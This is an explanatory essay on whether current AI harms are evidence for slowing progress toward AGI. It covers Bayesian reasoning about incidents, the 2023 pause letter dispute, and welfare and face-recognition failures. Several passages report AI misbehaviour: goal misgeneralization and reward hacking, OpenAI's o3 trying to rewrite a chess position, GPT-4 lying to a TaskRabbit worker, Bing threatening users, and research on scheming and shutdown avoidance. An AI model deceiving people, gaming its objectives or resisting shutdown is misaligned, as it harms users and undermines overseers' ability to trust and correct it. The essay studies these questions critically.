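# Are the harms of today's AI a reason to slow the path to artificial general intelligence?

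## What the dispute is about and how a failure can count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ in the level of performance they require. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) requires only good performance across a wide range of tasks, similar to a person's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, addresses systems at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Several companies are working towards AGI through frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Meanwhile, AI systems already in use or under test have done damage to people,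 property and institutions, and this damage is called present harm.

The dispute is over whether present harms are a reason to build more capable systems more slowly, or differently. People who think so argue that today's failures result from the same methods and commercial pressures that will produce future systems, and that companies that cannot control their current systems should not rush to build stronger ones. Their opponents accept that present harms are real but see them as separate problems, each with its own remedy, and think it is misleading to treat them as forecasts of AGI.

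"Slowing" can mean several things. A pause halts the training of more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Narrower deployment restricts where finished systems may act, but not how they are trained. A change of direction moves money to another kind of system, such as specialised tools instead of general-purpose agents. An argument for one of these can be useless for another. For example, if a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date, that is a good reason to keep it away from election questions but a poor reason to halt the training of its successor.

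A pause, the most drastic option, gained some unlikely backers in September 2026 when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for one, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Their calls leave open whether delay would itself reduce the danger.

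### What a harm could have to do with pace

Today's harms can inform how fast to pursue AGI because they can be evidence about later systems. The central fear about AGI is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. If a failure today comes from a training method that companies will keep using, it may recur in a more capable system, where it could do more harm. This inference requires some continuity between generations of models, which Shah and colleagues also assume. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, which lets developers test their safety methods as they go. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which work on preventing severe harm has to start before anyone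 has clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it, so the absence of an incident is not a sufficient reason to do nothing.

A harm may also be a direct result of haste. If a company released a half-tested system because a rival was about to release one, the hurry harmed people whether or not AGI ever arrives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, the risks to be rated included a competitive race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The argument from haste requires no forecast, but somebody has to show that more time would have prevented the harm, and many faulty systems took years to prepare.

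An incident can also show whether companies and regulators notice a fault, admit it and fix it. The technical cause hardly matters for this purpose, so an incident that is nearly worthless as evidence of misalignment may still count heavily in the argument over pace. What matters is how many months passed between the first complaint and the correction, and who had to complain. An agency that needs years to withdraw a crude scoring program will probably not be quicker with a system that its own staff cannot understand. By the same reasoning, a fast and thorough repair counts in favour of carrying on.

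Opponents of slowing reply mainly that present harms differ from the feared catastrophe in cause, remedy and scale. They point out that present harms mostly come from bad data, careless purchasing or criminal users, while the catastrophe would come from a very capable system with goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues likewise distinguish a path to catastrophe through accidents and misuse from one through goals that run against human interests, and note that the two paths presuppose different levels of capability. For present harms, the opponents recommend audits, liability, privacy law and a right of appeal, none of which requires slower research.

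Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that failures of narrow systems stay inside their domains, even when the consequences are dire, and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on the urgent harms. Part of its case rested on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That claim now looks doubtful, because Reuters found executives who put recursive self-improvement three to five years away, but the point about failures staying inside their domains does not depend on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar distinction based on evidence. It counts scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliability and breaches of privacy as established harms, and describes the evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control as unclear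 but growing.

Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI is hurting now. This dispute broke out in earnest over the 2023 pause letter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject the division between present harms and future catastrophe. They want a single field that covers every harm from AI, from bias to autonomous weapons, and judges each effort at prevention on its merits. That is a sensible way to organise research and decide who gets heard, but it leaves open whether a biased classifier is evidence of any future harm.

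### Failures of ability and failures of aim

How much we can learn about later systems from a failure depends on the kind of failure. A system can fail because it cannot do the task well enough (a failure of ability) or because it competently pursues the wrong thing (a failure of aim).

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got both out of one agent. Its makers had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train it to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from round to round. An expert bot moved through the same space and took the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which in this game usually earns a reward of about zero. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that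 took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot with all its old skill, steering neatly around obstacles and piling up negative reward. It could observe the losses and carried on. Nobody had ever rewarded it for following, only for the right order. (In reward hacking, another common failure of aim, a system earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task they meant.)

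Failures of ability tend to shrink as systems improve, almost by definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call them "mistakes" and give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their remedies include better AI, keeping AI away from extreme stakes, automatic checks on its actions, and release in stages. If a harm comes from incompetence, slower growth in capability may prolong it, which is awkward for advocates of slowing. The fitting response is to stop using the system for that job until it can do it.

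Pursuing the wrong goal is a different kind of failure from lacking skill. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better prediction means fewer blunders, but if the scoring is skewed, it also means better plans for reaching the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had made the underlying point in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where they wrote that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that is merely incompetent usually cannot.

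Another of the 2022 experiments shows this happening over time, and shows why the claim should be "may grow more dangerous" rather than "will". An agent earned reward for chopping trees in a small simulated world, where trees grew back faster the more of them were standing. At first it acted at random and the forest was fine. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, until it cleared all the trees in most copies of the world and earned next to nothing for a long stretch. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. Further learning fixed the fault, but only because a few trees could still sprout. With the minimum regrowth set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and had nothing left to learn from.

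In practice the two kinds are often hard to tell apart. Rose Hadshar, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), mentions a system that learned to call a tumour malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture. This was both a failure of aim, because the system was competently spotting rulers, and a failure of ability, because it could not diagnose cancer.

There is also some evidence against the tidy forecast that blunders will fade and leave wrong goals behind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

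error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, Qwen3, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Bias and variance do not correspond exactly to wrong aims and lack of ability, since a weak model can be wrong in the same way every time. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify a goal badly, the consistent error this introduces, which could look like the steady pursuit of a bad goal, would dominate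 as other errors fall towards zero.

### How far an incident should move an estimate

Suppose someone puts the chance that later systems will be seriously misaligned at 10%, and then an incident occurs. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the incident = odds before × likelihood ratio

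The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the incident is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say the incident was 60% likely if later systems will be misaligned and 20% likely if they will not, which gives a ratio of 3. If the estimated chance of misalignment was 10% before the incident, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio gives odds of 3 to 9, so the estimate rises to 25%.

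Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain seriously misaligned systems, and the incident occurs in 60 of those. It also occurs in 180 of the other 900, so a quarter of the 240 futures with the incident contain seriously misaligned systems. If the incident were instead 90% likely in futures with such systems and 80% likely in the rest, it would occur in 90 of the first group and 720 of the second. The ratio of the two likelihoods would be only 1.125, and the estimate would rise from 10% to about 11%.

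| Likely if misaligned | Likely if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after the incident | Estimate if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% | about 5% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 11% | about 5% |

People who argue from incidents usually dwell on how well the event fits the hypothesis. They tend to leave out the other half of the ratio, which is equally important: how often the event would have happened even if the hypothesis were false. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ask this of research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In one well-known experiment, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should stay about where it was.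 Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, do find some of the evidence convincing. They accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 really did try to cheat at chess, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

The last column of the table shows the estimate if the incident never comes. For the 60/20 incident, 40 bad futures then remain among 760, so the estimate has to fall to about 5%. A 24% chance of ending at 25% and a 76% chance of ending at 5.3% average out to the original 10%. Anyone who counts failures as evidence must therefore count good behaviour too. It also follows, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2023 essay on foreseeable changes of mind about AI, that a person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. Someone who is sure that future incidents will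 raise their estimate of the danger should raise it now.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments but would become more worried if evaluators demonstrated dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if 2030 came without such a finding. Even so, by the groups' own expectations, answering one of the best of these questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

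In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to forecast the size of such updates by estimating how several possible warning shots would change their probability of human extinction through AI by 2100. A warning shot is a limited incident that people take as evidence that a much worse one of the same kind may follow. The experts started from 17% on average. If AI systems shut a substantial number of people out of their bank accounts, elections or freedom of movement by 2030, the estimate would rise by a factor of 1.9, to around 32%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If no developer had to shut down an expensive power-seeking system by 2050, it would drop to 0.6 times its starting value. Four to six people answered each question, and for every question at least one of them would have learned little or nothing from the event.

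An incident can also change the danger it is evidence of. Commenting on the forum announcement of *Conditional Trees*, Will Aldred noted that a warning shot suggests a more dangerous world but might also frighten governments and companies into precautions that make the world safer. One of the researchers replied that concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, when asked about escalating incidents with many deaths, had lowered their estimates of doom, mostly for that reason. The simple calculation holds society's response fixed, so a forecaster has to account for how an incident would change it.

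### Where the counting goes wrong

Selective reporting distorts the calculation most. Ten laboratories might each run one independent test, with the 60% and 20% chances of failure from before, while a newspaper reports only that a model failed. At least one failure is practically certain if later systems will be misaligned, and 89% likely if they will not. The ratio for the newspaper's report is therefore about 1.12, which raises the estimate from 10% to 11% instead of 25%. The full record may even lower the estimate. Two failures and eight clean runs would cut it from 10% to about 0.4%.

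Retellings of a failure can leave out important details, as well as the runs in which nothing went wrong. Brookings retells how OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and adds that the researchers gave the model no guidance on how to do it. Summerfield and colleagues found that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf, and that the prompts are not public. The model still lied, but in a situation that invited a lie. That is worth knowing, but it is much more likely under the innocent hypothesis than the popular version of the story would be.

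Counting one cause many times is a subtler mistake, because every report may be true. Five independent incidents with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 243 and raise an estimate from 10% to 96%. If all five come from one faulty update, the first provides nearly all the evidence about later systems and the rest add almost none, however much harm they cause. In real cases the incidents are partly dependent, and nobody knows by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its own indicators have this problem, since they are presumably linked and no one can say how people should update if several came true together.

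The last kind of argument relies on a vivid likeness, in which an event seems more significant because it resembles a feared catastrophe. Summerfield and colleagues propose checking such arguments by changing the story while keeping its structure. When a model is told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it wavers, the result sounds like a machine fighting for its life. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in the same way, but nobody finds that alarming. A lack of vividness can also mislead people, by keeping them calm. Carlsmith describes accepting the arguments about AI for years without feeling their force, then feeling a jolt when he used a new model, even though he had already expected its abilities. Neither his earlier calm nor the jolt was new evidence.

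## The 2023 pause letter and the researchers who objected to it

The best-known call to slow AI development relied very little on harms that had already happened. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

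The letter based its case for a pause on four questions about whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and job losses were already live issues in 2023, but the letter treated even these as future risks and cited no victims or incidents. Its urgency came from a race between laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". That claim was about the present, but it described a lack of understanding and control rather than harm already done. The letter addressed present harms mainly through the remedies that the institute wanted alongside the pause, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media.

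Critics noticed the gap at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said that present and future problems were not mutually exclusive. It also mentioned some incidents, including a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a drug-design model could generate biochemical weapons. The institute used these cases to show that AI was already dangerous in the wrong hands, but did not draw conclusions from them about how later systems would behave.

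No pause came. Looking back in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had taken more action. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. How much of this the letter caused is hard to say. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT itself had alarmed many politicians.

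For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of those who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, made the argument from haste. He objected to companies releasing products they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering", and asked what would happen if railways worked that way. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent all the signatories, but it shows that some signed for reasons the letter barely mentioned.

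### The objection from researchers the letter cited

The letter's first footnote listed books on superintelligence and a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected to being cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they replied that the harms of AI are already real and result from the actions of people and companies. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that being able to ignore harms already under way is a privilege.

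The researchers who objected to the letter also wanted restraint, including laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products put out. They agreed with the institute about watermarks, and about not leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. But they thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" made a product sound like a being with its own intentions, which led users to trust its output too readily and shifted responsibility from the builder to the product.

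Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's focus on pace. They saw the race to larger models as a series of choices made for profit, "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A company could stop training new models for six months and still underpay the people who label its data. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, an article by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made the same complaint with examples. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause on new models would have helped neither CNET's readers nor those workers, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommended product safety and consumer protection law instead.

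The critics were right about the pause itself, at least for harms from models already in use, but they were less fair to the rest of the letter. Gebru and colleagues wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, although it called for liability and for tools to identify synthetic media. It did not address labour or the taking of data. The critics' charge that the institute had exaggerated what AI could do has also weakened as models have become far more capable.

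Tracing a harm to a company's choices also does not reduce the long-term danger. If a firm cuts corners on a chatbot to beat a rival, it will have the same motive when it builds something more powerful. Gebru and her co-authors did not draw that conclusion, but their view that the harms come from companies' choices gives it some support.

### A signatory who kept the two risks apart

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of language models, explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he had signed the letter even though he did not share the fear of imminent superintelligence. The essay appeared the day before the letter's official release. He was worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable, widely used systems with access to the outside world. He thought the risk depended more on power than on intelligence, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. As an example of growing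 access, he cited the start-up Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He also cited a warning from Europol, the European police agency, that criminals could use the models for fraud and terrorism.

The letter also cited a paper that made a related argument. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that AI well short of AGI could raise the risk of catastrophe from other sources.

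All this is a reason to act quickly, but it is a poor argument for the pause the letter proposed. Pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have changed GPT-4 or anything companies were connecting it to. Addressing Marcus's worry would require deploying models more narrowly.

He also had a second reason. He described language models as a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be even harder to control, and according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he was still making the comparison almost three years later. The comparison can hold even though Marcus also thinks that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. If he is right about that, AGI will use different methods and there is little reason to expect a chatbot's particular faults to reappear in it, but the companies, regulators and users may be much the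 same. Language models test whether these groups can control a technology they have already released, and in 2023 he thought they were doing it poorly.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

The dispute grew on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement did not call for a pause or mention present harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology.

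A more common response was that such talk distracts from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, argues that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. People also copy one another's concerns, so public attention tends to concentrate on the same issues. The essay adds that rules meant for a rogue superintelligence may conflict with other rules. Limits on the open release of models, for instance, might help contain such a system but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

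They also argued that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but putting known harms first does not weaken protection against extinction. They expected plenty of warning, because somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before an AI system could do without people, and each step would give humans a chance to intervene. If the warning came late or was hard to read, attending only to known harms would weaken protection against extinction. The essay's case for waiting therefore depends on its forecast, and the authors themselves distrust long-range forecasts of AI.

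Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, answered for the statement, which they had helped to write. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Their example was a health system that meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users. (They also cited the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud.)

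Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer. None of these is a pause, though the shift of money would probably slow progress in capabilities somewhat. Their health example is less convincing as a preview of AGI than their point about competition, which concerns the same companies under the same pressure. In the health example, people chose the wrong measure and other people could inspect and replace it, which may not be possible with a misaligned AGI. Both problems begin with a poor specification, but Brauner and Chan do not show that the health case makes a misaligned AGI likely.

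### Did it distract anyone?

Both sides mostly asserted their answers. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, later examined each premise of the distraction argument and found that its causal claims lacked evidence. Critics had said, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm about extinction.

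The most direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), surveyed the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

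The table gives the change in average rating among people who read the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | February or May study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

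If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating did, in the May study, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

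This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas the argument in Noema was about scarce time and money. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless took the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful. It counts the result against the claim that individuals get distracted, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

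In Google search data from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for most other topics showed no clear change. The adjustment cannot remove every other influence, such as a news story that raises interest in several topics at once.

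Funding for work on present harms did not suddenly collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute also received a larger annual sum than before, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures don't show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and foundations often decide on grants months in advance.

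Legislators' time is harder to measure, and it is what the critics cared about most. Existential risk certainly took up some of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the British summit of 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 largely with such risks in mind and the governor vetoed. At the summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. In Washington, Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy during the same months, though introducing a bill takes far less of a legislature's time than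 passing one.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports published by US state AI committees and found that the reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often discussed only briefly. If present harms got too little attention in the states, the promise of economic gain is at least as plausible an explanation as fear of extinction. Determining whether the letter and the statement diverted legislators' attention from present harms would require estimating what legislators would have done without them, which neither a survey nor a list of grants can show.

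Even a firm answer on whether present harms and future risks compete for attention would not settle the argument about pace, because that is a different question from whether one is evidence for the other. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon may have to choose between discussing false fraud accusations and discussing loss of control, but the accusations could still be a reason to expect worse from later systems. Marcus compared the risks of AI to sepsis and cancer, which doctors can treat at the same time, but a case of sepsis is not evidence that anyone will get cancer. Most of the researchers in the 2023 debate were arguing about priorities. Marcus, in his point about rehearsal, and Brauner and Chan, in theirs about common causes, did give reasons to think that present failures foreshadow later ones, but they did not estimate how often such failures would occur even if AGI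 were going to be safe.

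## Automated welfare decisions and false face matches

Some of the best-documented harms from automated systems involve welfare agencies and police. Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused people of owing money or committing fraud, and police in the United States jailed people after face-recognition software misidentified them. Courts and official inquiries have examined many of these cases in detail, so they are useful for testing whether present harms are evidence about AGI.

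### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to 2010. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights and treated any gap between this average and the income the person had reported as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. Her average is A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$500 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, although she reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumed steady earnings all year, which few students or casual workers have. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry, confirmed in *Royal Commission into the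 Robodebt Scheme* that the method was also unlawful.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some went without food, and some killed themselves. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, records that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about the income averaging in 2017. He recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Tribunal members struck down the method in numerous individual cases and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but none of this ended the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres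 Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Redress took even longer. In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, adding to a 2021 settlement reached before the inquiry's evidence emerged. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts the government had raised.

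Robodebt is a doubtful example of AI harm. The scheme used no machine learning, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake. Automation increased its scale, because a computer could produce debt notices much faster than staff could check them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration used something closer to AI. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But much of the damage came from decisions people made without the model. Officials investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud and treated their customers as suspects. They also read the law as requiring parents who had made a small mistake to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

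In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of redress, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the redress budget is heading towards €12 billion. The foundation that four in five claimants choose for additional damages completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's late-2027 deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade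 die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague also held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

The number of victims is disputed. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims. The tax administration apparently could not tell afterwards which parents it had wrongly treated as fraudsters.

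### Arrests after false face matches

Face-recognition software converts a photograph of a suspect into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face in a database, and returns the closest matches. It measures resemblance and cannot establish that the culprit is in the database. If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people, a search of a million photographs would return about ten innocent people. Because the software selects lookalikes, a witness who agrees that one of them resembles the suspect adds little evidence of guilt.

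Police practice makes such errors more likely. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites records showing that Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of one year's searches. It also describes an American Civil Liberties Union test in which Amazon's software, on its default setting, falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set a stricter threshold, but at least one police customer said it had not known this.

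CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. The true number may be higher, since suspects do not always learn how police identified them. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false face match, and her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In Jacksonville, Florida, a mistaken arrest cost a father $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*).

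These arrests have not stopped, though courts have begun to impose consequences. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, and agreed not to make arrests based on a match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown he was not at the bank. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio says in his complaint that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

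### The argument that these systems simply did not work

Raji and her co-authors argue that many harms blamed on powerful AI come from systems that do not work. They examined 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused harm, and sorted the causes into impossible tasks, bad engineering, failures after release, and false or misleading claims about what a product could do. Michigan's MIDAS program, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to detect cheating in English exams and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas based on these results, although it lacked the expertise to check them.

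The paper therefore recommends asking whether a system works before asking whether it is fair or explainable. If it does not work, there are no benefits to weigh against the harm, and existing law against misleading claims may be enough to deal with the seller. The paper also says that critics of AI too often believe the advertising. It calls the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature", because that fear presupposes that the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective.

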